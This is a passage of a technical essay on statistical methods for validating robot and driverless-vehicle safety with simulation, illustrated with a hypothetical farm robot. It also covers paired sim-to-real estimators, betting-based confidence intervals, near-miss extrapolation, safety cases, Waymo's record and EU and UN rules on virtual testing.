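An estimate from real trials alone has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. With unlimited simulation, the correction reduces this variance only if $2(1-\rho) < 1$, so the correlation $\rho$ must be above 0.5. In the fruit example it is 0.57. With a correlation of zero, the correction would double the variance.

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term of the variance. Even with a million simulated runs, the interval for the fruit-picking arm would stay at about ±0.11, because nearly all the remaining variance would come from the 60 pairs.

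Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They tested how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled the other objects. They also tested π0, a general-purpose policy, after extra training on seven objects. They scored partial successes between 0 and 1 and used 60 pairs each time.

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
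|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% interval by 14%, from a width of 0.187 to 0.16. An ordinary large-sample interval would have narrowed by about a quarter, because the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores was about half that of the real scores. SureSim's interval probably narrowed less because it also has to be valid for small samples.

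The test with no gain is the most relevant to safety. The real arm's average score in that test was 0.98, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. A robot that is nearly ready for deployment should also fail rarely, so a simulator that is useful for this correction early in development may not be useful by then.

The method also requires the pairs to be a random sample of the scenarios in the larger simulation. The team could only approximate this, because the paired objects were real toys and the extra simulated ones came from a library of 3D models. With four starting positions, π0 averaged 0.820 in simulation on the toys and 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is about 0.78, which is lower than the real average of 0.825 on the toys. This gap could be due to chance, or the library objects may have been harder.

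A tester can raise the correlation without more real trials. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for the policy in both runs of each pair, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions. Determining which of two simulators has the higher correlation takes several hundred pairs, according to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026).

### Giving the simulator less weight

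If the correlation is low, the tester can scale down the simulated outcomes. This is the method of *control variates*:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \beta S_i).$$

A weight $\beta$ of 1 gives the earlier estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best weight and the resulting variance:

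$$\beta = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With this weight, any nonzero correlation reduces the variance. The table gives the variance relative to using real trials alone, assuming unlimited simulation and equal variances.

| Correlation | Weight of 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
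| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| −0.05 | 2.10 | 1.00 |

A simulator that reconstructs recorded events can greatly reduce the number of real trials needed. Luo and colleagues used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections to estimate a car's average closest distance to another vehicle. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken about 807 samples. But that correlation may mostly reflect which recorded scenes had other cars nearby, and it is weak evidence that the simulator predicts near-collisions well.

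For a four-legged robot following speed commands, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.07, and 200 pairs gave almost no benefit. Luo and colleagues then trained a model on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one. The correlation rose to 0.62, and they calculate that 145 pairs would match 200 real trials. That calculation leaves out the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195, so the saving is about five trials.

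Control variates can also produce 95% intervals that contain the true value in fewer than 95% of repeated experiments, because the tester has to estimate the best weight and the variance from the pairs. With few pairs, the estimated variance can be too small, which makes the interval too narrow. Badithela and colleagues found that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, could get worse as they added simulations. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of pairs, which is a good reason to prefer them when real trials are scarce.

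*X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for matched pairs. It trains a neural network to predict real outcomes using data from simulations, older policies and other places, then corrects the predictions with real outcomes held out of training. This reduced the variance by up to 38.4%, but the method still needs real trials from the situations in which the robot will work.

### Assuming a limit on the gap

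A tester with no real trials can assume a limit on the gap between simulation and reality. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, first derive bounds that hold if the simulator is exact, then widen them to allow for a gap of a stated size. For a pass-or-fail test, the gap is the real failure probability minus the simulated one.

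If 10,000 simulated runs produce no failures, the upper bound on the simulated failure probability is about 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the tester assumes that the real failure probability is at most one percentage point higher, the upper bound on the real probability is about 1.03%. Nearly all of that bound comes from the assumed gap, which more simulation can't reduce. To support a claim of one failure in a million runs, the tester would have to assume a gap smaller than one in a million.

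A single number also can't show how the gap changes with the situation. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the number with a function of the robot's state and the command it receives. On the farm track, such a function could be small for gentle braking on dry ground and large for hard braking on mud. A controller can then be cautious only where the gap is large.

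Their function bounds the average difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, not the gap to a real robot. They assume the simulator is close to reality. They also ran a controller built on an earlier gap function 1,000 times from the same start. The simulated robot collided 44 times because the earlier method ignored random variation and assumed that the simulator always gives the same result.

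### Betting on real outcomes

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to predict the outcomes of real trials without pairing simulated and real trials one to one. Each simulator in a bank supplies an average outcome and a variance. Before each real trial, the program bets on whether the outcome will be above or below its current estimate. It bets more when the simulators predict a large difference from that estimate with little variance, and trials with larger bets count more in the final estimate. The program gives more weight to simulators that predict the outcomes well.

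This April paper gives an estimate but no confidence interval. In tests on a real robot arm, most of the simulator banks did better than a plain average, but a deliberately skewed bank didn't help. The betting program's winnings help check whether its advantage is real, because a program with no advantage has at most a 5% chance of ending with 20 times its starting capital.

In August, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, added an interval. For every candidate value $m$ of the true average, the program starts with a capital of 1. After each real outcome $y$, it multiplies the capital by

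$$1 + \lambda\,(y - m),$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake, which it must choose before seeing the outcome. If $m$ is the true average, the bet is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program therefore rejects each $m$ whose capital reaches 20, and the remaining values form a 95% interval.

The simulators affect only the stake, so bad simulators make the interval wider but don't raise its error rate above 5%. The interval also stays valid if the tester checks it after every trial and stops at any time.

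In tests that included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled arm, the intervals were on average 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. With 30 trials or fewer, they were 32% narrower. This average leaves out SureSim, which needs matched pairs that most of the tests didn't have. Many of the "simulators" were artificial probability distributions with no model of the robot. Much of the gain may therefore come from covering a wide range of plausible averages and variances rather than from simulated physics.

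### Approving repeated updates

A robot's software changes after deployment, and each version needs a new estimate. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) proposes a method called Dejavu that tests an update on real data before the update controls a real robot. The data come from the current policy, which must already be safe.

The method reweights these runs as in importance sampling. If the new policy is twice as likely as the current one to brake early in some situation, a run with early braking there counts double. The weighted average estimates how much harm the new policy would cause. The new policy goes into service only if a betting-based upper bound on this average is below a chosen limit.

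Each test has some chance of approving an unsafe update, and these chances add up. In the simplest version, the first update gets half of the total error allowance, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares $1/(1\cdot2),\,1/(2\cdot3),\,1/(3\cdot4),\dots$ add up to 1, so the total stays within the allowance however many updates follow. Dejavu also passes the share of each successful test on to later tests. The experiments allowed a 10% chance that at least one deployed policy, including the first, would exceed the limit.

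The guarantee requires independent runs, an environment that doesn't change and a known cap on the weights. The current policy must also sometimes take the actions that the new policy prefers. If the farm robot always brakes at the same moment, its records can't show what would happen if it braked earlier. Tangri and Calliess tested the method only on three simulated benchmarks, with up to 10 million steps of simulated data standing in for real trials. A policy counts as safe if its *average* harm is below the limit, which doesn't rule out rare serious accidents.

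The table compares what the methods need and what happens when the simulator is poor.

| Method | Real data | Main assumption | Effect of a poor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference (SureSim) | Matched pairs | Pairs are a random sample of the scenarios | Interval can be wider than with real trials alone |
| Control variates | Matched pairs | The same, with enough pairs to estimate the variance | Little or no gain |
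| Assumed gap | None | The real gap is no larger than assumed | Bound can be wrong |
| Gap function | None in the published tests | The detailed simulator is close to reality | Controller can fail on the real robot |
| Betting with an interval | Real trials without pairs | Trials are independent | Wider interval |
| Dejavu | Runs of the current policy | Safe start, overlapping actions, unchanged environment | Good updates take longer to pass |

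### Why rare failures are different

These methods suit a success rate near 0.7, where 60 trials contain plenty of successes and failures. When failures are rare, the real trials may contain none. If all 60 pairs of simulated and real trials are safe, every difference is zero, and the usual formula gives the correction a standard error of zero. But a simulator that misses a real failure in one run out of 50 would still produce 60 safe pairs about 30% of the time.

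Betting doesn't avoid the problem. For a candidate failure probability $m$, the largest allowed stake multiplies the capital by $1/(1-m)$ after each safe run. After 60 safe runs, the capital reaches 20 only if

$$(1-m)^{60} \le \frac{1}{20},$$

so the method rejects only failure probabilities above about 4.9%. This is the zero-failure bound from the real trials alone, and even perfect simulators can't improve on it. Confirming a rate of one failure in a million would take about three million safe trials.

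Testers can learn more from a few real trials by choosing the conditions. On the farm track, a long delay on dry ground occurs in 80 of every 10,000 runs, and the simulated robot stops with 0.2 m to spare. If 60 real trials in this condition are all safe, its failure probability is below about 5%, so it contributes at most about 4 failures in 10,000 runs. Sixty random trials, all safe, would show only that the overall failure probability is below about 500 in 10,000. But testers must know how often long delays occur to use the targeted result, and they still need evidence for the other conditions. A short delay on dry ground occurs in 7,200 of every 10,000 runs, so even a tiny failure rate there would matter. Testers can get that evidence from ordinary operation, because these runs are common and not especially dangerous.

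Dangerous conditions are harder to pair with real trials. Testers can put a dummy on the track, but they can't safely test which way a startled child would run. Fast collisions also damage the robot, so the team may stage only slow versions. Suppose the simulator overestimates braking on mud, making the braking distance from 1 m/s 10 cm too short. From 2 m/s, the error would be 40 cm, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A correction based on the slow trials would then be only a quarter of what the faster case needs.

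Luo and colleagues write in *Sim2Val* that their kind of validation is only one part of the full process, and that rare extremes and known failure types need separate attention.

### Near misses as substitutes for accidents

Because accidents are rare, testers often count *surrogate events*, usually near misses, which are more common and should indicate the same danger. For vehicles, one common definition of a near miss uses the *time to collision*, the time until two objects would meet if neither changed speed or direction. A robot 3 m from a person and approaching at 2 m/s has a time to collision of 1.5 s.

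A count of near misses isn't an accident rate, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. *Extreme value theory* can link the two by fitting a curve to the near misses and extending it to the point of collision. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) does this for simulated traffic, where a time to collision of zero or less counts as a crash. The usual curve for events beyond a threshold is the generalised Pareto distribution:

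$$P(\text{more than } y \text{ beyond the threshold}) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far a typical near miss goes beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly more extreme cases become rarer. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

The wet farm track from the previous section shows how this works. In 1,000 real stops, about 82 would have a safety margin below 1 m, and these would fall below it by 0.2 m on average. A failure is 1 m beyond the threshold. With a shape of zero, the estimated failure probability is

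$$0.082 \times e^{-1/0.2} \approx 0.00055,$$

which is correct. Simply counting failures in 1,000 stops would most likely give only the earlier upper bound of 0.3%.

However, the tester has to estimate the shape, and with 82 near misses the standard error is about 0.11. If the average near miss stays the same, a shape of −0.1 gives a failure probability of 0.0002, while a shape of 0.1 gives 0.001, five times as high. The data can't reliably distinguish these two shapes.

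The curve also works only if accidents are extreme versions of near misses. If the camera never detects the person in one encounter out of 1,000, the robot doesn't brake in that encounter. This raises the failure probability to about 0.0016, almost three times the estimate, without adding any near misses. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including no such missed detection.

Researchers can compare predictions for road traffic with crash records, though these are limited. A new farm robot has no such records, and data from cars may not apply to it. An update can also change how near misses relate to accidents, for instance if the robot learns to pass people more closely but more predictably.

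Even a correct collision rate doesn't show how much harm to expect, because a time to collision of one second can mean a slow approach from half a metre away or a fast one from five metres away.

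## What simulation can support in a safety claim

The table lists several kinds of claims about a robot that engineers use simulated runs to support. Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it and depends on an assumption that is harder to check.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Assumption most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| It can fail like this | A failing run that others can replay, ideally staged on the real robot | The simulator is right about this one situation |
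| Version B is safer than version A | Both versions run in the same random scenarios, which neither has trained on | The simulator's errors affect both versions equally |
| It fails this often under these assumptions | Random or weighted runs, a confidence bound and paired trials | The disturbance model matches real operation |
| It is safe enough to deploy | All of the above, plus severity, exposure, operating limits and monitoring | The description of the environment leaves out nothing important |

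The first claim, that the robot can fail in a particular scenario, needs no probabilities and requires the simulator to be right only about that scenario. Once DeepMind's team had watched a real robot arm close a laptop on a pair of scissors, the claim no longer depended on the video model. Without a real trial the claim is weaker, since three of the eight predicted failures on the Californian test track were false alarms.

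Suppose engineers compare two versions of the farm robot's software, A and B, by running both in the same 10,000 random scenarios. Both versions fail in 20 of them, only A fails in 45, and only B fails in 20. If the versions were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would happen about 0.3% of the time. A simulator error cancels out if it affects both versions equally, but often it doesn't. For example, A might slow to 1 m/s beside hedges, while B stays at 2 m/s and relies on faster detection. If the real braking on wet ground is 1.3 m/s² instead of the simulated 2 m/s², A needs 13 cm more than predicted to stop and B needs 54 cm more, so the simulation makes B look safer relative to A than it is.

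A failure rate also depends on the disturbance model, and leaving mud out of that model hid more than half of the failures on the wet track. DNV names three conditions for such a rate: the simulator reflects the real system well enough, the assumed operating conditions are appropriate, and the statistical requirements hold. It argues that a conditional claim is still valuable if its conditions are explicit, because others can then challenge them. That seems right, but the conditions have to be stated wherever the rate is quoted, including in sales brochures.

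Deciding on deployment also requires estimating how much harm the failures would cause. If 1,000 farm robots each have two encounters a year like the one on the track, they will have 2,000 encounters and about 13 failures. In three of these the robot stops 20 cm short of the person, in nine it just touches them, and in one it hits them at 1.3 m/s. Simulation cannot determine whether that is acceptable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for driverless vehicles, defines a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Another principle, which Hodge and colleagues find in the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, is to keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A robot can meet the first principle but fail the second if it is safer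 than a human driver but lacks a cheap sensor that would make it safer still.

Meeting a fixed pass mark in simulation doesn't show that a robot is safe. *ROBOGATE* tests a robot arm in 68 scenarios and passes it only if it has no collisions, succeeds in at least 92% of its grasps and meets three other limits. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real work, 68 runs without a collision would rule out only collision rates above about 4.3%, at 95% confidence.

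In their survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for robot arms into formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. They count a higher success rate or better robustness as safety evidence only when it is explicitly linked to a hazard. By this standard, many published robot benchmarks support no safety claim. They also find that formal support is weak for long tasks that involve contact, so makers of household robots have to rely mostly on statistical and empirical evidence.

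### A safety case for the farm track

A *safety case* is a structured argument that connects the evidence to the safety claim. New UN rules on automated driving use this approach instead of a single performance threshold, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

For the farm robot, the top claim could be that when a person appears 3 m ahead, the robot comes closer than 0.5 m in fewer than one encounter in 200. The maker supports it with five smaller claims, using invented results:

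1. The robot works only on dry or wet ground. The evidence is a test of the moisture sensor that keeps it in the shed when the track is muddy.
2. On such ground it fails in at most 0.24% of encounters, with 95% confidence. The evidence is 16 failures in 10,000 random runs.
3. The simulator is accurate in these conditions. The evidence is measured stopping distances and paired trials with a dummy.
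4. The simulated conditions match the farm. The evidence is a year of records of the ground and the reaction delay.
5. The maker will notice if any of this is wrong. The evidence is a test of the logging system, and the name of a person with the authority to stop the robots.

An assessor then looks for ways each step could be false. If the moisture sensor misses one muddy run in ten, the true failure rate rises from 0.16% to 0.21%, and the top claim is still true. If the sensor works but rain slows detection, as in the earlier example where delay and ground were linked, the rate is 0.32%, which makes the second step false but not the top claim. If both happen, the robot sometimes drives on mud just when its detection is slowest. The rate is then 0.58%, and the top claim is false. The assessor therefore has to check combinations of problems as well as each problem alone, which is easier when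 the argument is written down.

A safety case for one farm can't simply be copied to the next. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, under draft UN guidance a vehicle's safety case would also have to fit the particular system and its operating conditions, and assessors should judge each case on its own merits.

### How the tests came about

The same 10,000 runs can be strong or weak evidence depending on who chose them. A manufacturer that picks its own scenarios will tend to pick ones its engineers have thought about, and they have probably already fixed the failures in those. Under the EU law, the approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, target and road curvature for the physical tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes two proposals from the UN discussions. The engineering society SAE proposed that authorities could identify situations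 missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for more tests. The European Commission proposed that assessors could draw on the manufacturer's safety case when selecting scenarios for confirmatory tests, which could be virtual. SAE's proposal looks more useful to me than tests drawn from the safety case alone, which would miss the same situations the safety case missed.

The developer may also have trained on the test scenarios, or used the scores to choose between versions. Suppose twenty versions of the farm robot's software each have a true failure rate of 65 in 10,000 runs, and each is tested in 1,000 runs. There is a 58% chance that at least one of them fails no more than twice. A developer who ships that version and reports its score will claim a failure rate of at most 0.2%, less than a third of the true rate. Testing the chosen version on new scenarios removes this error.

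The point at which the team stopped testing matters for a similar reason. A robot that fails in 1.5% of runs will eventually produce 300 safe runs in a row, after about 6,100 runs on average. If the team makes a small patch after each failure that doesn't lower the failure rate, then restarts the count, it will eventually report 300 safe runs and a failure probability below 1%. The assessor therefore needs the whole test history, including the abandoned attempts.

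After a software update, only part of the evidence still applies. If the farm robot's camera software changes, its braking measurements remain valid, but the team has to measure its reaction delays again and repeat the simulated runs that used them. Simulation has an advantage here because a team can repeat 10,000 runs overnight, which it can't do with a year on the farm. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that UN rules regulate AI through manufacturers' internal processes, so that model updates wouldn't need re-approval. That would save time, but it would mean relying more on manufacturers' own tests.

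### The dispute over unforeseen events

Developers argue that they can't wait for rare dangers to turn up on the road. Kalra and Paddock concluded from their mileage calculation that developers need other methods besides road testing, including simulation. Waymo argues that simulation exposes its software to cases that its cars would almost never meet. Simulation also avoids the ethical objection to staging such dangers with real people.

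Critics reply that the events nobody thought to simulate make up most of the remaining risk. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Suppose ten common hazards cause half of a robot's accidents, and 10,000 rare ones cause the other half in equal shares. Fixing the ten common hazards halves the accident rate. Fixing a hundred of the rare ones then reduces the remaining rate by only 1%, and each is hard to find. Missy Cummings makes a related complaint that companies test their world models too little.

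As Hodge and colleagues explain, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Verification deals with the known unsafe scenarios, and validation has to look for the unknown unsafe ones.

The developers' best answer is that an event can be new in its details without requiring a new response. A car that stops for any large object in its lane will stop for an elephant without having practiced with one. This argument works well for obstacles but less well when the robot has to understand what a scene means, for example when a row of cones closes a road or a farm worker waves the robot back.

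Road tests miss rare events too, but simulated miles aren't equivalent to real ones. Suppose an event that nobody has thought of causes trouble once in a million miles. It should turn up about 270 times in 271 million real miles, but a billion simulated miles will contain it only if somebody, or some generator, put it there. The central issue in the dispute seems to be that simulation is much better at producing dangers engineers can describe, while only real-world operation samples the ones they can't.

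### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo is the best test case because it relies heavily on simulation and has a large driverless fleet. It reports billions of simulated miles. It also reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles, based on its own analysis, which Fortune covered in November 2026.

Those miles included unforeseen events at their natural frequency, and those events didn't cause enough injury crashes to cancel the improvement, which is evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument. But the record isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement came from simulation. Waymo also used track tests, human safety drivers, detailed maps and a gradual choice of cities, and there is no comparable fleet that didn't use simulation. The figure also covers only injuries, not deaths. At the American average, 271 million miles would produce about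 three deaths, too few for a precise comparison.

In the later freeway failures, Fortune reported, several driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. On 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026. At the end of the month Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet.

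Roadworks are easy to foresee, and the EU law of 2022 already lists them among the situations for on-road tests, so the construction closure doesn't prove that the critics were right about unforeseen events. The flooded roads behind the May recall were foreseeable too. In both cases, the engineers seem to have known about the hazard, but the cars still mishandled some version of it.

That is uncomfortable for developers for a different reason, because simulation should be strongest on known hazards. As with the flooding, Waymo may not have simulated the situation, or may not have had a fix ready. The simulated closure may also have been more orderly than real ones. Each explanation implies a different weakness, and the reported facts aren't enough to tell which is right.

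The closure also shows that counting injury crashes misses some failures. A car that drives around a police roadblock without hitting anyone doesn't add to the count. A tester who had written a safety property requiring the car to obey closures could have searched for this failure in simulation.

### What the rules ask of virtual tests

The EU law, which is the most detailed, lets manufacturers use simulation, but approval can't rest on simulation alone. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including one with a pedestrian crossing the lane at 5 km/h and, where relevant, one with temporary roadworks.

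The law judges a simulator by five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, how sound its code and data are, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. Among other things, the manufacturer has to

- keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification
- make runs with random elements repeatable and measure how much they vary
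- look for inputs that make the simulator unstable or unrealistic
- estimate the numerical errors
- find the parameters that affect the results most
- justify the difference it tolerates between simulation and reality.

For the farm robot, the check on numerical errors would catch the coarse time step that made the simulated stopping distance 10 cm too short, but only a comparison with real ground would reveal that the simulated mud lacks ruts. The law sets no numerical limit on the gap between simulation and reality, so much depends on how hard the authority questions the manufacturer's justification.

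The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), allows unlimited production of cars that park themselves, which were previously limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. It did not change the simulator requirements. In return for lifting the limit, it caps the cars' speed at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision in their direction of travel, a much stricter standard than matching a human driver.

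The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the UN rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. The other text is a Global Technical Regulation. Each country decides whether to incorporate such a text into its own law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking comments until July 2027.

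UN News (2026) reports that the UN regulation will require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems and to use test environments, including virtual ones, that meet strict credibility criteria. Japan's representative explained, in a session summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that the regulation relies more on safety management systems, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. According to the paragraphs quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, assessors must check that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case, and the manufacturer must state its measure of coverage and its target. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. The quoted paragraphs don't support that conclusion, since they count real-world testing as one of the three sources of evidence.

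The criterion in the quoted text is reasonable coverage of *foreseeable* conditions. This is sensible because nobody can demonstrate coverage of unforeseeable ones, but monitoring after approval must then address the critics' main worry.

Some problems remain open. In October, Japan raised concerns about driving systems that consist of a single AI model, because it is hard to reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. A British paper from the same month listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors. GlobalAutoRegs lists both papers.

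Safety requirements are vaguer for robots that don't operate on public roads. The industrial robot standards give little guidance on learned policies. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers many farm, warehouse and household machines. It requires an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and makers of autonomous machines to document how they tested them. Mobile machines must work in an enclosed area or detect people and obstacles nearby. The regulation has no equivalent of the EU's simulator requirements for cars, but makers could reasonably borrow those.

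Makers can follow SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), eight-stage guidance from the University of York. Hodge and colleagues, also at York, place simulated scenarios in three of the stages: finding hazardous interactions with the environment, testing the edges of the operating conditions, and verifying the finished system. They note that SACE encourages testing for scenario coverage but gives little help with doing it.

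### Using field data to update the model

Once the robot is in service, its records can correct the disturbance model. Return to the original track model, in which 5% of encounters take place on mud and 65 of every 10,000 fail. Suppose the first 200 recorded encounters include 24 on mud. If the engineers treat their original 5% as equivalent to 100 observations, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{5 + 24}{100 + 200} \approx 9.7\%.$$

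The engineers can update the estimate without new simulations by reweighting the old runs, as in importance sampling. Each run on mud now counts 1.93 times and every other run 0.95 times. The estimated failure probability rises from 65 to 111 in 10,000, and the engineers can reconsider whether the robot should work on mud at all.

Reweighting works only for conditions that the old runs contained. If the records show people walking towards the robot but every simulated person stood still, reweighting cannot account for the walking people, and the engineers need a new search.

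A monitoring system can use near misses and similar indicators for early warning. The European Commission tested two such indicators on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle in front correctly distinguished the crash 88% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83% of the time. The indicators are therefore useful for sorting recordings, but they are much less reliable as alarms, because crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false.

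People the camera never detects are still missing from the records, so the update can make the robot look safer than it is. Reports from farm workers, or a second sensor that the driving software doesn't use, can reveal some of these cases.

It also helps to decide before deployment what result would stop the robots, because a maker who has written down a threshold will find it harder to explain away failures that reach it. The safety case for the farm track claimed fewer than one failure in 200 encounters, so 400 encounters should produce at most two failures on average. If the claim were true, six or more would occur less than 2% of the time, so six failures could serve as the threshold.
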